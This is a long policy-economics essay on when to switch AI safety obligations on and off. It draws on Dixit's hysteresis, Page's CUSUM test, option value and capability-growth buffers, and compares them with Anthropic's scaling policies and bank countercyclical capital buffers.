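The last two terms for the active firm are the value of producing forever at today's price. *AP*^(−*α*) is the value of being able to quit, which grows as the price falls, and *BP*^*β* is the value of being able to enter, which grows as the price rises. The exponents *β* and −*α* are the two solutions of ½*σ*²*x*(*x* − 1) = *ρ*, here 2.79 and −1.79. The four remaining unknowns are *A*, *B* and the two thresholds. The active firm must be worth exactly *k* more than the idle one at the on-threshold and *l* less at the off-threshold. At both thresholds, the two values must also have the same slope with respect to price, because otherwise the firm could gain by moving the threshold a little.

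Solving the four equations puts entry at 1.47 and exit at 0.77, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.70. An idle firm that sees a price of 1.20 would profit if the price stayed there, but if it enters and the price falls, it loses the entry cost of 4. If it waits, it loses only a few months' profit. An active firm at a price of 0.90 loses money every year, but it stays open because if it quit and the price recovered, it would have to pay the 4 again. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that real firms also hold off until the price is well above long-run average cost, and then keep going through long periods of operating losses.

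Cheap switching does not make the gap disappear. When switching costs are small, each threshold lies roughly

(¾ *σ*²(*k* + *l*))^(1/3)

from the running cost, with that cost set to 1. Because of the cube root, cutting the switching cost to an eighth only halves the gap. Even a safeguard that is fairly easy to take down and put back deserves visibly different on and off levels.

For an AI obligation, the price corresponds to the harm the obligation prevents each year, the running cost to the yearly burden of complying, and *k* to the cost of building the safeguards. If the safeguards cost as much to build as four years of compliance, a regulator using Dixit's figures would impose the obligation when the harm prevented is 47% above the running cost and lift it when the harm prevented is 23% below.

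Dixit's argument for delaying exit applies well to lifting AI rules, because regulators and companies would have to pay again to rebuild what they dismantled. His argument for delaying entry is a doubtful guide to imposing them, because his firm loses only profit by waiting, while a regulator might face a disaster it can't undo.

Dixit's central case assumes no trend, while AI capabilities have been going up. Solving the same equations with a price that rises by 1% a year on average lowers both thresholds, to about 1.39 and 0.72, so an upward trend is a reason to start earlier and stop later. Late exit also doesn't hold in every case. *‘Reverse Hysteresis’* (Weeds, 1999) studies a firm whose research project has unpredictable outcomes, and finds that the firm still starts late but may abandon the research early, at times even while expected profits are positive. A designer who wants a low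 off-threshold therefore has to show that restarting is expensive.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

The rules so far switch on a single reading. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*), with an alarm when *S* reaches *h*.

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest reading and *k* (unrelated to Dixit's *k*) is a reference level, usually halfway between the normal level and the level worth detecting. Readings above *k* raise the total and readings below *k* lower it, but the total never falls below zero, so a long run of low readings can't build up a negative total that would hide a later rise.

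In this example, the normal level is 50, the dangerous level is 55, the standard deviation is 5 as before, *k* is 52.5 and *h* is 25. If the readings are 54, 49, 58, 57, 55, 61, 56 and 60, the total goes 1.5, 0, 5.5, 10, 12.5, 21, 24.5, 32, and the alarm sounds at the eighth review. A conventional control chart, which reacts only to readings three standard deviations from normal, would not have sounded an alarm, because the highest reading was 61 and its threshold is 65.

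Lowering the alarm level *h* shortens the delay in detecting a change but raises the risk of false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a shift in the average of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. The shift happens at observation 500. With *h* at 2, the test detects it 60 observations later. Setting *h* to 1 would make the test faster, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

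*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets up the test for readings with the same average and standard deviation as the example here. With *h* at 25 points, it gets one false alarm every 465 readings on average. That chart tests for both rises and falls, and a test for rises alone gives a false alarm about half as often. The table shows approximate results for a rises-only test at three alarm levels.

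| Alarm level *h* | Average reviews between false alarms | Average reviews to detect a rise to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 39 | 4.4 |
| 15 points | 118 | 6.4 |
| 25 points | 930 | 10.4 |

For comparison, a plain on-threshold of 55 detects the rise in two reviews but gives a false alarm about once every six reviews. The factory setting of 25 points is clearly wrong for AI. With quarterly reviews, it would give a false alarm less than once every two centuries, but it would take two and a half years to detect a real change, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. An alarm level of 10 looks more sensible, although its delay of about 13 months is still long.

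Tolerating more false alarms is an inefficient way to shorten the delay. Between the top and bottom rows, false alarms become 24 times as frequent, but the delay falls by less than 60%. Xie and colleagues explain that when false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by a measure of how much the readings differ before and after the change. For a shift in the average, that measure grows with the square of the shift, expressed in standard deviations. More precise measurement therefore helps much more. If testers halve the standard deviation by averaging four runs at each review, they can keep false alarms at one in 930 reviews and cut the delay from 10.4 reviews to about 3.3.

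Page's test has unusually strong theoretical support. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) surveys the work of Gary Lorden, who proved in 1971 that as false alarms become very rare, no other procedure has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. He measured false alarms by the average time to the first one. Later work showed that a slightly modified version of the test is exactly optimal at any rate of false alarms.

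But these proofs assume that the statistician knows how the readings behave before and after the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls this assumption "extremely oversimplified" and studies the case where neither pattern is known exactly. AI evaluators face this case, since no one knows in advance what scores a newly dangerous model will produce.

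A more basic mismatch is also present, because Page had in mind a production line, with a steady flow of similar items and one moment at which something goes wrong, whereas a capability test produces a few readings on each model before a different model replaces it. A cumulative sum is better suited to things that arrive continuously, such as reported incidents, successful jailbreaks or attempts at misuse. It could also be used to decide when to lift an obligation, by adding up evidence that the level has gone down. A designer could set a higher alarm level for that downward total than for the upward one, so that lifting an obligation requires more evidence than imposing it.

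### Option value when either mistake may be permanent

Dixit's firm gains by waiting because it might learn something before it commits. Fifteen years earlier, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year had used this argument to favour caution in irreversible environmental choices, such as building on wild land.

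Suppose developing a piece of wild land would bring in 6 this year and 6 next year. If left wild, the land provides no benefit this year, but next year its owner will learn whether preserving it is worth 20 or nothing, with even odds. Developing now is worth 12, and preserving the land for good is worth 10 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours development. But waiting a year is worth 13 on average, because the owner can keep the land if it turns out to be worth 20 and otherwise develop it and receive 6. Without the news, waiting would be worth only 10, so the chance to learn adds 3. This is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

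Option value can be a reason to restrict early or to wait, depending on which commitment is irreversible. It favours holding back a model's weights, because a company can't recall them after release, but it also favours waiting before requiring a safeguard if companies would have to spend heavily on it and couldn't recover the money. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies this tension in climate policy, where it may be better to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) reports an earlier result of Kolstad's that faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if controls involve no sunk cost, but that the effect of uncertainty can go either way once some of the cost is sunk.

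A small example shows what decides it. A safeguard is worth having if a model is dangerous, which has probability *p*. A trial will settle the question in a year. If the model is dangerous and the safeguard is missing during that year, the permanent harm is *H*. If the safeguard is in place and proves unnecessary, the part of its cost that nobody can recover is *S*. Whoever decides should act now if

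*pH* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from acting now. With *p* at 20% and *S* at 10, acting now is right if the harm during the year would exceed 40. If the company could recover three quarters of the cost, *S* would be 2.5 and the harm would only need to exceed 10. An obligation that a company can undo cheaply should therefore have a lower on-threshold. *S* should also include lost benefits. If a restriction delays a medicine, the deaths of patients in the meantime are as permanent as any harm from waiting.

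Pindyck gives an example in which the value of waiting doubles the threshold for adopting a policy. The policy costs $2 billion and would end the emissions of a pollutant that decays by 2% a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. The damage avoided has a present value of $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors adopting the policy at once for a net gain of $0.5 billion, and would favor it at any damage above $16 a ton. But future damage is uncertain, with a volatility of 20% a year, and the option to adopt later is worth $0.78 billion, which is more than the gain from adopting now. It is therefore better to wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. With twice the volatility, the threshold rises to about $60.

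Whether this supports very high thresholds for AI, where future damage is highly uncertain, depends on how the harm arrives. In Pindyck's model, a short delay adds only a little more pollution to the stock, so *H* is small, while adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, so *S* is large. A catastrophe that could happen during the delay makes *H* large, and the conclusion can reverse. Pindyck also points out that his result requires a policy that locks in future costs, and that assuming all of them are sunk may be extreme.

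Economists have argued over how generally the case for flexibility holds. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount invested. Later papers concluded that it often fails when people can choose any amount and benefits are not proportional. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that several of the conditions earlier papers had called necessary are only sufficient, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute matters little for a trigger that switches an obligation on, because that is an all-or-nothing choice, but it matters more for obligations that tighten by degrees.

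This argument for waiting applies only when waiting brings information. If the trial is likely to be ambiguous, or to finish after the next model is released, as Anthropic found with its study of biological risk, the delay has expected harm but no option value.

### Whether a late off-threshold becomes a ratchet

Sunk costs, noise and permanent harm are reasons to lift obligations later than a single threshold would. Critics can fairly object that the obligations may then never be lifted, and that one imposed because of a single unlucky reading could outlast the technology it was meant for. In the example with an on-threshold of 50 and an off-threshold of 40, a model whose true level is 50 would wait an average of 44 reviews, or 11 years at one review a quarter, for a reading low enough to lift the obligation.

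The problem is worse with real AI capabilities, which seldom decline from one model to the next. A rule that switches off only when capability falls to a lower level therefore appears to provide an exit, but in practice it stays on once triggered. The objection is correct about any such rule, and raising the off-threshold by a few points would not answer it.

One response is to give the obligation an expiry date. Suppose a reading above 50 imposes it, and it lapses after four reviews unless the average of those four readings is also above 50. The average has a standard deviation of only 2.5, so noise is much less likely to push it across the threshold. If the true level is 45, the obligation has a 2% chance of being renewed at its first expiry date. Under the rule with an off-threshold of 40, it would have a 50% chance of still being in force by then. If the true level is 55, renewal is 98%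 likely, and if the obligation does lapse by mistake, the next reading will usually restore it.

Expiry makes the trigger somewhat less stable. For a model exactly at 50, renewal has an even chance, and the expected number of switches in 20 reviews rises from 0.8 to about four, which is still less than half as many as with a single threshold. An expiry date also limits how long a false activation lasts but does not prevent it.

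Theory also gives some support to obligations with an end date. Pindyck cites Kolstad's finding that temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones when policymakers were still learning about the damage. This is one result from a climate policy model, but the logic is general because a one-year commitment has a smaller unrecoverable cost than a permanent one, so *S* is lower and the on-threshold can be lower too. A company or legislature may also be more willing to accept an early trigger if it knows when the obligation will end.

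A date must be paired with an exit test, which is a description, written before activation, of the evidence that would lift the obligation. The test must refer to something that can improve. A lower capability score rarely qualifies, but a well-designed trial in which novices gain nothing from the model could, as could new controls on the materials an attacker would need. A health ministry faces the same question when it has to say which figures would end an epidemic restriction. Without such a test, the people who decide on renewal will argue about what counts as safe when each side has most to gain from its own definition.

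The expiry date may also arrive before the evidence does. If the obligation then lapses automatically, slow research becomes a way to escape it, but if it continues automatically, the ratchet returns. The inequality from the previous example can set the default. Suppose that building the safeguard accounted for 8 of its original cost of 10, and that running it for another year would cost 2. If the probability of danger is still 20%, starting was justified only if a year's harm would exceed 40, but continuing is justified if the harm would exceed 8, because the construction cost can't be recovered. If evidence then lowers the probability to 2%, continuing is justified only if the harm would exceed 98.

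## How large a buffer should be and how often to review

An on-threshold set at the dangerous level takes effect too late, because capability keeps rising while people test the model and put safeguards in place. The threshold has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for that growth. The size of this buffer depends on how fast capability grows and how often people check it.

### A formula for the buffer

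Suppose a developer tests its models on fixed dates. In the worst case, a model scores just below the on-threshold on one of those dates, so nothing happens. Capability then rises until the next review. It keeps rising while the developer runs the tests and decides what they mean, and again while engineers install the safeguards. The safeguards arrive in time only if capability is still below the dangerous level when they are ready. The first score may also have been too low, in which case the model started closer to danger than it seemed. Adding these up gives

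buffer = growth rate × (review interval + testing time + time to install safeguards) + allowance for measurement error.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale, can supply a growth rate. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This example also assumes six months between reviews, three months to test and install safeguards, and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The assumed error, at least, is realistic, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, implies an error of about that size.

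Only a score that is too low can cause a missed alarm, so the allowance has to cover errors in one direction. For 95% confidence, it is 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 points. The buffer is then

14 × 9/12 + 3.3 = 13.8 points.

That is about a year of progress. For scale, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model must gain about 13 points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

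| Growth per year | Review interval | Time to test and install safeguards | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 6 months | 3 months | 13.8 points |
| 14 points | 3 months | 3 months | 10.3 points |
| 14 points | 6 months | 1 month | 11.5 points |
| 28 points | 6 months | 3 months | 24.3 points |
| 28 points | 3 months | 3 months | 17.3 points |
| 28 points | 6 months | 1 month | 19.6 points |

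Delay affects the size of the buffer more than measurement precision does here. At 14 points a year, each month of delay adds 1.2 points to the buffer. Halving the measurement error would shrink it by 1.6 points, about as much as cutting the delay by six weeks, and raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would add only 1.4. Installing safeguards a month faster shrinks the buffer as much as shortening the review interval by a month, and a company can install them faster by building them before the trigger fires.

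A wide buffer makes the developer act early. At 14 points a year, capability takes nearly 12 months to rise by 13.8 points. The safeguards would be ready three to nine months after the model passed the on-threshold, on average about six months before anyone needs them. Quarterly reviews with the smaller buffer would cut this average lead to a little over four months. Doubling the number of test rounds therefore avoids about six weeks of early safeguards, which is not worthwhile if each round becomes less thorough.

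If growth rose to 28 points a year, a buffer of 13.8 points would leave four and a half months between one review and finished safeguards. If testing and installation still took three months, reviews would have to come every six weeks. At 42 points a year, those three months would use up the whole allowance for growth, and no review schedule would be frequent enough. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth had already nearly doubled once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was of a similar size.

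### Where the formula falls short

The formula treats growth as steady, but scores jump when new models are released. The best score in Epoch AI's data rose 14.2 points in nine months, from 147.5 just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7. The formula allows 10.5 points for growth over that time, so this rise would have used up the error allowance as well. The best score rose even more, by 17.5 points, in the nine months starting just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

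A single company's best score can rise even more. Anthropic's best model in the data scored 144.4 in late September 2025, and nine months later its best scored 162.5, a rise of 18 points. These are the worst windows, picked in hindsight, and each score has its own error. But the buffer is meant to cover the worst case, and a trigger usually applies to one company's models, not to the industry's average trend.

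One remedy is to allow more for error, using Epoch AI's range for the next record-setting model, which accounts for how far models scatter around the trend. For 12 November 2026, the trend was 168.0 and the top of the 90% range was 174.1, about 6 points higher. Allowing 6 points instead of 3.3 gives a buffer of 16.5, enough for the first of those jumps but not the other two. A company with Anthropic's record would need a buffer of about 21 points, with 18 for growth and 3.3 for error.

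A buffer this wide is also hard to turn into a test. In Epoch AI's model, the expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*slope* × (*capability* − *difficulty*))),

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it reaches 50% on some test. If the test has the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21, a model 13.8 points short of danger should score about 5%. Evaluators would have trouble telling 5% from a few lucky answers, so the on-threshold would be close to the bottom of the scale. On a test with a gentler slope of 0.08, the same model should score about 25%, which is easier to work with. A rule with a large buffer therefore needs a second, easier test for its on-threshold, and somebody has to show that success on the easier test really does come first.

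The general index may also be a poor measure of specific dangers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that its pool of tests contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so hacking ability could grow at 28 points a year while the general index grew at 14. A designer should take the growth rate from tests in the trigger's own field, even if there are fewer of them.

### Reviews by calendar, by growth and by event

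The example assumes reviews on fixed dates, which are the easiest to enforce because anyone can see whether a date has passed. They also catch the slow gains people get from an existing model through better prompts and tools. However, they fail when progress is uneven. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, a gain equal to four months of average progress. A developer that tested on 1 June and waited for its next half-yearly review would not have caught that gain until December.

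A developer can instead test whenever its models have improved by a set amount, so that reviews come more often when progress speeds up. If reviews are due after every 7 points of growth, which takes six months at 14 points a year, doubling the pace raises the buffer from 13.8 points to 17.3. With reviews every six months, it would rise to 24.3. The buffer still grows because models improve twice as much during the three months of testing and installation.

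Reviews triggered by growth in a metric fail when capability rises but the metric doesn't. For example, inference scaling raises capability without increasing training compute. If the metric is instead a score on a quick test, someone has to run the test continually, and it may measure the wrong thing.

The other option is to review after an event, such as a new model, a serious incident or the discovery of a way round the safeguards. Event-based reviews catch sudden changes that happen between scheduled reviews, but gradual improvement may never trigger one. Someone also has to notice the event and admit that it counts. Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, for example, a 30-day deadline for some updates starts only when the company itself determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

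These weaknesses are different enough that a rule can reasonably require a review at whichever comes first: a date, an amount of growth or an event. It can also set the date according to how close the model is to danger, by running the formula backward:

time to next review = (distance to the dangerous level − error allowance) / growth rate − time to test and install safeguards.

With the inputs from the first example, a model 20 points below the dangerous level would need its next review within about 11 months, and one 10 points below would need it in less than three months. The developer would then do most of its testing when the result might change a decision.

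### Testing intervals in practice

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came close to the formula. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger somewhat below the level of capability it was worried about, and aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could continue safely during the tests.

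Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the parts of this buffer multiply rather than add. In the sixfold buffer, the fourfold interval left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute grew roughly 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a factor of 1.5 is about six weeks of growth, and the full buffer is about six months. If effective compute took half as long to double, the full buffer would last about three months.

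Six weeks is a plausible time for testing, but it leaves no time for installing safeguards. The 2023 policy dealt with that by promising to pause training if a test fired and the safeguards were not ready. A pause stops the growth, so the buffer doesn't have to cover installation time, provided the company keeps its promise. Without a pause, nine months of delay at 35-fold growth a year would call for a buffer of about 14-fold, more than twice what Anthropic had. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in 2026, so it can no longer rely on a pause to justify a small buffer.

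The arrangement had problems within a year. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some of the tests had lacked basic prompting techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one field, the company had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with the techniques it had.

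Showing that a test fires at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute is hard, because the developer has to know where the dangerous level is. No one had a model known to be at that level, and the aim was to avoid making one by accident. A developer can measure how scores rise from one model to the next and extrapolate, but extrapolation is least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly.

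Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to forecast informally how much a model might improve before its next test.

A three-day delay did no harm in itself, and the argument for slower, better tests is fair. Adding three months between reviews requires 3.5 more points of buffer on the Epoch index. The longer interval is worthwhile if rushed work makes a model look more than 3.5 points weaker than it is. But Anthropic also judged that its tests were unlikely to have missed much, so the gain from a longer interval is less clear.

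The longer interval also called for a wider buffer. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, multiply a model's effective compute by three each year, or by about 1.7 in six months. If the model had also gained just under fourfold from training, its effective compute would be 6.9 times the level at its last test, exceeding the old sixfold buffer before the next round of tests began. Under the three-month limit, it would have reached 5.3 times that level, just within the buffer.

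The newer policy had a useful safeguard for models just below a threshold. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could limit the increase to less than fourfold until stronger protections were in place. This works like reviewing sooner when a model is closer to a threshold, but at the officer's discretion.

Most other developers had promised less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they commit to test their models, because they did not commit to a regular schedule. Anthropic was the only company to set intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and Microsoft promised them at least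 every six months.

The study scored documents, and a company may test more often than it promises. But outsiders can't tell whether a buffer is large enough without knowing the longest time a model might go untested. Stelling and colleagues also found that ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking risks outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable or models becoming easier to misuse. Such changes can lower the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The growth rate in the formula should therefore be the speed at which the gap closes, counting both the model's improvement and the fall in the dangerous level.

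### Reviewing the model and reviewing the rule

Reviewers can check whether a model's score has reached the threshold, or they can reconsider whether the rule's threshold, test or obligation is right. A rule needs a smaller buffer when the model is checked often, but reconsidering the rule often gives people who dislike the obligation more chances to weaken it.

Suppose pressure has a 10% chance of weakening an important term at each rule review. The chance of at least one such change in three years is 27% with annual reviews and 72% with quarterly reviews. In reality, the chance would vary from one review to the next, because a company has little to gain from moving the threshold until a model is near it, and once a model has just crossed, everyone knows which change would release it.

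Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the two kinds of review at a bad time. If a test fired before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before training resumed. The company needed some way to correct its tests, because a test designed to fire early will sometimes fire much too early. But staff would have had to judge the test while an expensive training run was paused, knowing that finding the test too cautious would allow the run to resume. The policy did require the board of directors to approve updates, which put the final decision a little further from the people running the project.

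Frequent revision also weakens a rule while it is still in force, because a company that expects new terms in three months has less reason to spend heavily today on safeguards that those terms might not require. One company's revision can also give other developers an excuse to weaken their own commitments, as Williams and Freund worried would happen after Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Each new version also gives outsiders more to check. Anthropic, which publishes a log of its changes, issued five versions between February and July 2026, some of which only clarified wording or added oversight.

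A rule that nobody may revise is no better, because tests go out of date within a year or two and revisions can fix unclear wording. The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy, for example, cleared up an ambiguity about how to count the three months. It would be better to let the people in charge of a rule tighten it at any time but loosen it only on dates fixed well in advance. Those dates might come once a year, or less often, as in fisheries that set quotas for three years at a time. A looser version would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun, so that no company could escape a result by changing the rule after seeing it.

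Some numbers should change without a review of the rule. If the rule contains the formula instead of a fixed buffer, each review of the model can supply a new growth rate, and the buffer widens when progress speeds up. But with growth of 14 points a year, nine months of delay and METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic (1.1 to 2.9 times), the formula gives buffers from 14.8 to 33.7 points. Whoever picks the growth rate would in effect pick the buffer, so the rule should name the index, the period over which to measure growth and the body that does the calculation. It could also let the buffer widen after one review but narrow only after two in a row support the lower figure.

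## Evidence from bank capital rules and trading halts

Bank regulators have used a formula of this kind since the 2010s. It turns a measure of lending into an extra capital requirement, and national authorities review the result every quarter. Stock exchanges use a simpler trigger that stops trading when prices fall by a set amount. Both fields have a longer record than AI of what happens when a signal is noisy or when people can anticipate reaching a threshold.

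### How the countercyclical capital buffer works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Regulators require it to be at least a set percentage of risk-weighted assets (the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). After the 2008 financial crisis, they added the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up while credit is booming. Regulators release the buffer when trouble comes, so that banks can take losses without cutting their lending.

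The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives a three-step calculation. The regulator divides the debt of households and non-financial companies by GDP. It then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend, which leaves the credit-to-GDP gap. Finally, it converts the gap, in percentage points, into a suggested requirement:

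buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 and stays at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is above 10. A gap of 6 gives 1.25%.

Because the requirement rises gradually with the gap, a one-point error in the gap changes the requirement by only about 0.3 percentage points. With a single step at 6, the same error could switch the whole 2.5% on or off. A slope therefore provides some of the stability of separate on- and off-thresholds, but only for obligations that can vary in amount, such as capital or the testing and monitoring an AI developer must do. It can't be applied to a ban on releasing a model's weights, which is either in force or not.

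Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in required capital, while a cut takes effect at once. Raising capital takes time, and a bank that had to do it immediately might lend less instead. A delayed cut would force a bank that was already losing money to hold on to capital it needed to use.

The guidance gives a worked example using British data. The gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006. Even with a year's notice, the full 2.5% would have been in force when the crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, but later Bank of England analysis suggests that banks needed 3.5–5%.

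A good signal for imposing an obligation may be useless for lifting it. The formula would have worked much less well for releasing the buffer than for imposing it. By early 2009, the British gap had risen to 23.8 because credit kept growing while GDP stalled, so a mechanical rule would have held the buffer at its maximum in the middle of the crisis. The committee therefore tells authorities to use judgement and to look at bank losses and market prices when deciding on a release, although it found no indicator that worked reliably for this.

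### Revisions to the credit gap

The gap depends on the trend, and nobody can estimate the current trend well without later data. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) measures how much this matters in the United States. For each quarter from 1980 to 2010, it compares the gap calculated using only data up to that quarter with the gap calculated from the full series.

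With the Basel method, the revisions had a standard deviation of 4.73 points, compared with 6.35 for the gap itself. On the sloping part of the formula, a revision of that size would move the buffer by about 1.5 percentage points, more than half its maximum. The early estimate had the wrong sign 27% of the time. Almost all of the revisions came from new estimates of the trend, and little from corrections to the underlying statistics.

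To see how this would affect a trigger, Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that regulators acted whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. Only 40% of the alarms still looked justified in the full data, though the early estimate caught 91% of the quarters that the full data put in the top tenth. Several false alarms fell between 2001 and 2003. They estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points at the end of 2001, when the US economy was just leaving a recession, would have reduced lending by $45 billion to $141 billion.

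*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but defends it as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. This defence is reasonable because a regulator needs the early estimate to rise before crises, whether or not it matches a later estimate. Some of the alarms from 2001 to 2003 may have been early rather than false. The full-sample trend includes the boom that ended in 2007, which makes the years before it look more ordinary.

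The indicator still misses dangers that start elsewhere. The German gap averaged −11 in the year before Germany's 2007 crisis, which came through its banks' foreign exposures.

Estimates that an AI model is a certain number of months "ahead of trend" have the same weakness, because the next few releases will change the trend and therefore the estimate for today's model. This is another reason to base a trigger on the level of a named measure.

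### The British buffer since 2016

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has announced six increases in its buffer and withdrawn two of them before they took effect.

| Decision | Rate announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5%, from March 2017 | Withdrawn before it took effect |
| July 2016 | 0%, at once | Increase announced in June 2017 |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | Further increase announced in November 2017 |
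| November 2017 | 1% | In force when the pandemic began |
| December 2019 | 2%, from December 2020 | Withdrawn before it took effect |
| March 2020 | 0%, at once | Increase announced in December 2021 |
| December 2021 | 1% | Further increase announced in July 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2%, from July 2023 | Still 2% in November 2026 |

The first withdrawal followed the vote to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016), sterling fell by 9% and British bank shares by an average of 20% in just over a week. On 1 July, the committee cut the capital buffer rate to zero, nearly nine months before the increase was due to take effect. The cut had a real effect because the supervisor immediately lowered a separate supervisory requirement, under which banks already held capital against some of the same risks.

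The committee raised the requirement so that banks would have capital to use if a shock came, and lowered it within four months because one did, not because it had decided that the risk was lower. In April it had published a strategy describing when it would release the buffer, so outsiders could check the July decision against it. The law required the committee to consider the Basel formula, but the committee recorded that the formula did not change its view.

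The committee also promised to keep the rate at zero until at least June 2017 unless the outlook changed materially. In March 2020, it gave similar guidance for at least 12 months. These dwell times matter because a bank that expects the requirement to return next quarter won't use the freed capital to lend. Poland's authorities have set a longer one, saying that in principle they won't refill the buffer within two years of a release.

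### The positive neutral rate

A British credit boom caused neither the referendum result nor the pandemic, so no measure of credit would have warned of them. Regulators responded by making the buffer depend less on warnings. Under a positive neutral rate, banks hold a buffer when risks are neither low nor high, before anyone can see a particular danger. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted or were adopting one, at rates from 0.5% to 2%. One reason they gave was uncertainty in identifying risks, which can mean that a buffer is too small or comes too late.

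Britain adopted a neutral rate of 1% in 2016 and announced a rise to 2% in 2019. The Bank of England offset the second step by reducing other requirements, so total loss-absorbing capacity stayed about the same while more of it became releasable. Most jurisdictions did not reduce other requirements, so their banks had to hold more capital. Herrera-Bravo, Pirovano and Scalone (2024), in *The importance of being positive*, found that the cost is limited if banks build the buffer gradually while they are profitable. Muñoz and Smets (2024), in *The Positive Neutral Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, calculated an ideal rate of 1.8–2.5% for the euro area. That figure comes from a model, and few countries have yet released a standing buffer in a crisis.

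Regulators can still face pressure to loosen a standing requirement. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for banks' total high-quality capital from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets in December 2025. In November 2026, the committee announced a consultation on lower requirements for domestic lending, but warned that going much further "would risk financial instability". Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026) reports that it kept the countercyclical buffer at its neutral rate of 2%.

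The equivalent for AI would be a set of safeguards, such as monitoring, security and a tested way to restrict access, that every frontier developer maintains regardless of the latest test results. Triggers would add further measures to this baseline. A false negative would do less damage because some protection would already be in place, and a trigger would have fewer measures to activate. The drawback is that developers of harmless models would also have to maintain the baseline.

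### Whether the 2020 releases supported lending

Official figures can overstate the effect of releasing capital. The Bank of England said that its 2016 cut removed £5.7 billion of requirements and raised banks' lending capacity by up to £150 billion, or up to £26 for each pound released. Edge and Meisenzahl used estimates that American banks reduce lending by $1.86 to $3.16 for each dollar of capital shortfall. If the same ratios held for a release in Britain, £5.7 billion would support £11 billion to £18 billion of loans.

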